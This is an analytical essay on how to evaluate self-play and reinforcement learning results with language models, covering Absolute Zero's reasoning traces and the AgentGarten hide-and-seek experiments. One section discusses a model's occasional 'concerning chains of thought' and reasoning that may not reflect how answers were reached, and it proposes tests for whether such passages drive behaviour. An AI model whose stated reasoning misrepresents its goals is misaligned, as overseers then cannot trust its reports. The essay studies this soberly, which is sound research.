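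Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally, because the algorithm can't reward an answer that never appears. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Ministral-3-14B improved from 14.9% to 50.2% on small logic puzzles but stayed at 0.2% on large ones and at zero on the largest. They explain that self-play needs some minimum ability to start from.

The line between strengthening a behaviour and creating one isn't sharp. Suppose a solution needs two steps, and a model takes each independently in 1% of its attempts. It will take both in about one in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each rate to 50%, the model will take both in 25% of attempts. The full solution is then new for practical purposes, even though the model occasionally took each step before.

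To measure what training added, researchers should check how often the starting model shows the behaviour, using the same prompts they give the trained model and enough samples to detect a low rate. They should also try asking the starting model for the behaviour directly. If it checks its work in 55% of answers when told to, and the trained model does so in 60% without being told, training has mostly changed when the model checks its work. If prompts and examples never raise the starting model's rate above 5%, the case that training built something new is much stronger.

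### Written reasoning as evidence

Unlike Control's recordings, a language model's reasoning is text that researchers can search for patterns. Zhao and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning, listing possibilities, and trial and error emerged during training. The solver's answers grew longest on problems that asked for an input, because it kept trying inputs until one produced the right output. It also often wrote plans as comments in its programs.

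The comments are weak evidence that self-play created a new way of planning. Programmers often write such comments, so the model must have seen many of them, and Zhao and colleagues note that a much larger model for formal mathematics behaves similarly. The growth in answer length is more informative, because it varied by problem type in a way that fits what each type requires. Comparing answer lengths with the starting model's on the same problems would show how much of this variation existed before self-play.

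Another risk is treating the text as a reliable account of the model's goals. Zhao and colleagues write that their Llama-based model occasionally produced "concerning chains of thought", which they call an "uh-oh moment" and say shows the need for work on safety. The warning is reasonable, but "occasionally" doesn't specify how often this happened or whether the model also did it before self-play.

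An alarming passage could reflect a goal that affects what the model does. The model could also be imitating the many stories people have written about hostile machines. The prompt may contribute too. Absolute Zero prompts the setter to write a problem that is hard to solve and "meant to be an I.Q. test" for a "test subject". A model following that prompt might write about outwitting somebody without having that aim outside the exercise.

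The reward doesn't help to distinguish these explanations. It depends on the format and the result, not on whether the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A model that boasted before writing a program could get the same reward as one that planned soberly and wrote the same program.

Researchers could first count alarming passages in, say, 10,000 outputs from the starting model and 10,000 from the trained one, using both the original prompt and a neutral one that doesn't mention a test subject. If the passages disappear with the neutral prompt, the original prompt was probably responsible. Researchers could then delete such a passage halfway through an output and let the model continue. If it goes on to write the same kinds of problem, the passage had little influence on them. If removing the passage changes what the model does in repeated trials, but removing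 a harmless passage of the same length doesn't, there is much more reason for concern.

### Hide-and-seek with a pretrained agent

*AgentGarten* (October 2026) combines all of these difficulties. It returns to hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by GPT-6 Astra, a pretrained model from OpenAI. Another neural network generates images of the world from each agent's position, and the agents act by writing short Python programs. The hider prepares the scene before the seeker takes over.

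The agents learn by taking notes. After each round of five games, each role reviews what it did and saw, and adds lessons to its own "playbook", which starts empty. In the next round, the agents read the lessons collected so far. The playbook is another skill library, and its entries need testing like any others. An inherited playbook is "another attempt's claims, not ground truth", according to the instructions for one of the project's other worlds.

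By round 4, or after at most 20 games, hiders were using panels to build a shelter. By round 10, seekers were using a ramp to get over walls. The original agents needed about 25 million and 100 million episodes to reach similar stages. The difference is described in the abstract as a large gain in learning efficiency. But as the main text explains, comparing the figures doesn't give a direct ratio of efficiency, because the original agents started from random weights and the new ones had already learned about objects, tools and geometry.

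The evidence for the new milestones is thin. It comes from one recorded run, illustrated with three games, and *AgentGarten* doesn't report how often hiders built shelters or seekers used ramps in each round. The evidence supports the claim that the agents did these things, but not that they could do them reliably.

It is also unclear where the strategies came from. The agents may have discovered them by playing, applied general knowledge (such as that panels block views and ramps help people climb), or recalled them from texts about the 2019 study, which describe the same strategies. *AgentGarten* attributes them to general knowledge but reports no test for recall. Its appendix includes the instructions for four other worlds but not for hide-and-seek, so readers can't check whether the wording hinted at the strategies.

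One of the three games does suggest learning through play. A seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. The seeker could not have known from text how far this ramp was from the wall. This is evidence that it learned where to put a ramp, but it may have had the idea of using one from the start.

The project's other worlds are less likely to have published solutions. Two cars that had to swap ends of a narrow bridge took 71 seconds in the first round and 41 in the fourth, which suggests that the playbooks helped, but with only one episode per round, luck could explain much of the improvement. In a quarry world, the scores over four rounds were 30, 0, 30 and 90.9. None of these worlds is a contest between opponents, so they provide little evidence about what competition adds.

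As a simple first check, researchers could give the model the instructions for hide-and-seek and ask it to list promising strategies before its first game. If shelters and ramps are on the list, the agents didn't discover them by playing. Researchers should also run late games with an empty playbook. If those agents use ramps as often as agents with ten rounds of notes in their playbook, the notes aren't responsible for the ramp use.

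Separating transfer from recall is harder, because in both cases the agent has the idea before it plays. Box surfing could help. It worked in 2019 only because of a quirk in the simulator, so general knowledge of boxes gives an agent little reason to try it. Researchers could use a simulator without that quirk and count how often seekers climb onto a box, hold on to it and try to slide. If seekers do this in their first games, they are probably recalling the 2019 study.

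Changing the game's description is a weaker test. Researchers could call the game a delivery exercise and replace the ramps with sloping rocks without changing the physics. This should hinder recall of the study more than use of general knowledge, but a capable model might recognise the game anyway. A model trained without text about the study would be a better comparison, although removing every summary and retelling from its training data would be difficult.

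To test for discovery, researchers could add a quirk that no text describes and that common sense wouldn't suggest, such as panels that become transparent when two of them touch. An agent relying on recall or general knowledge would push the panels together and be seen. If hiders with a playbook learned over several rounds to leave gaps, while hiders without one kept pushing the panels together, the hiders with a playbook would have discovered something in the game. Researchers could then run the same rounds with a seeker that moves at random to see whether the hiders needed an opponent to discover it.
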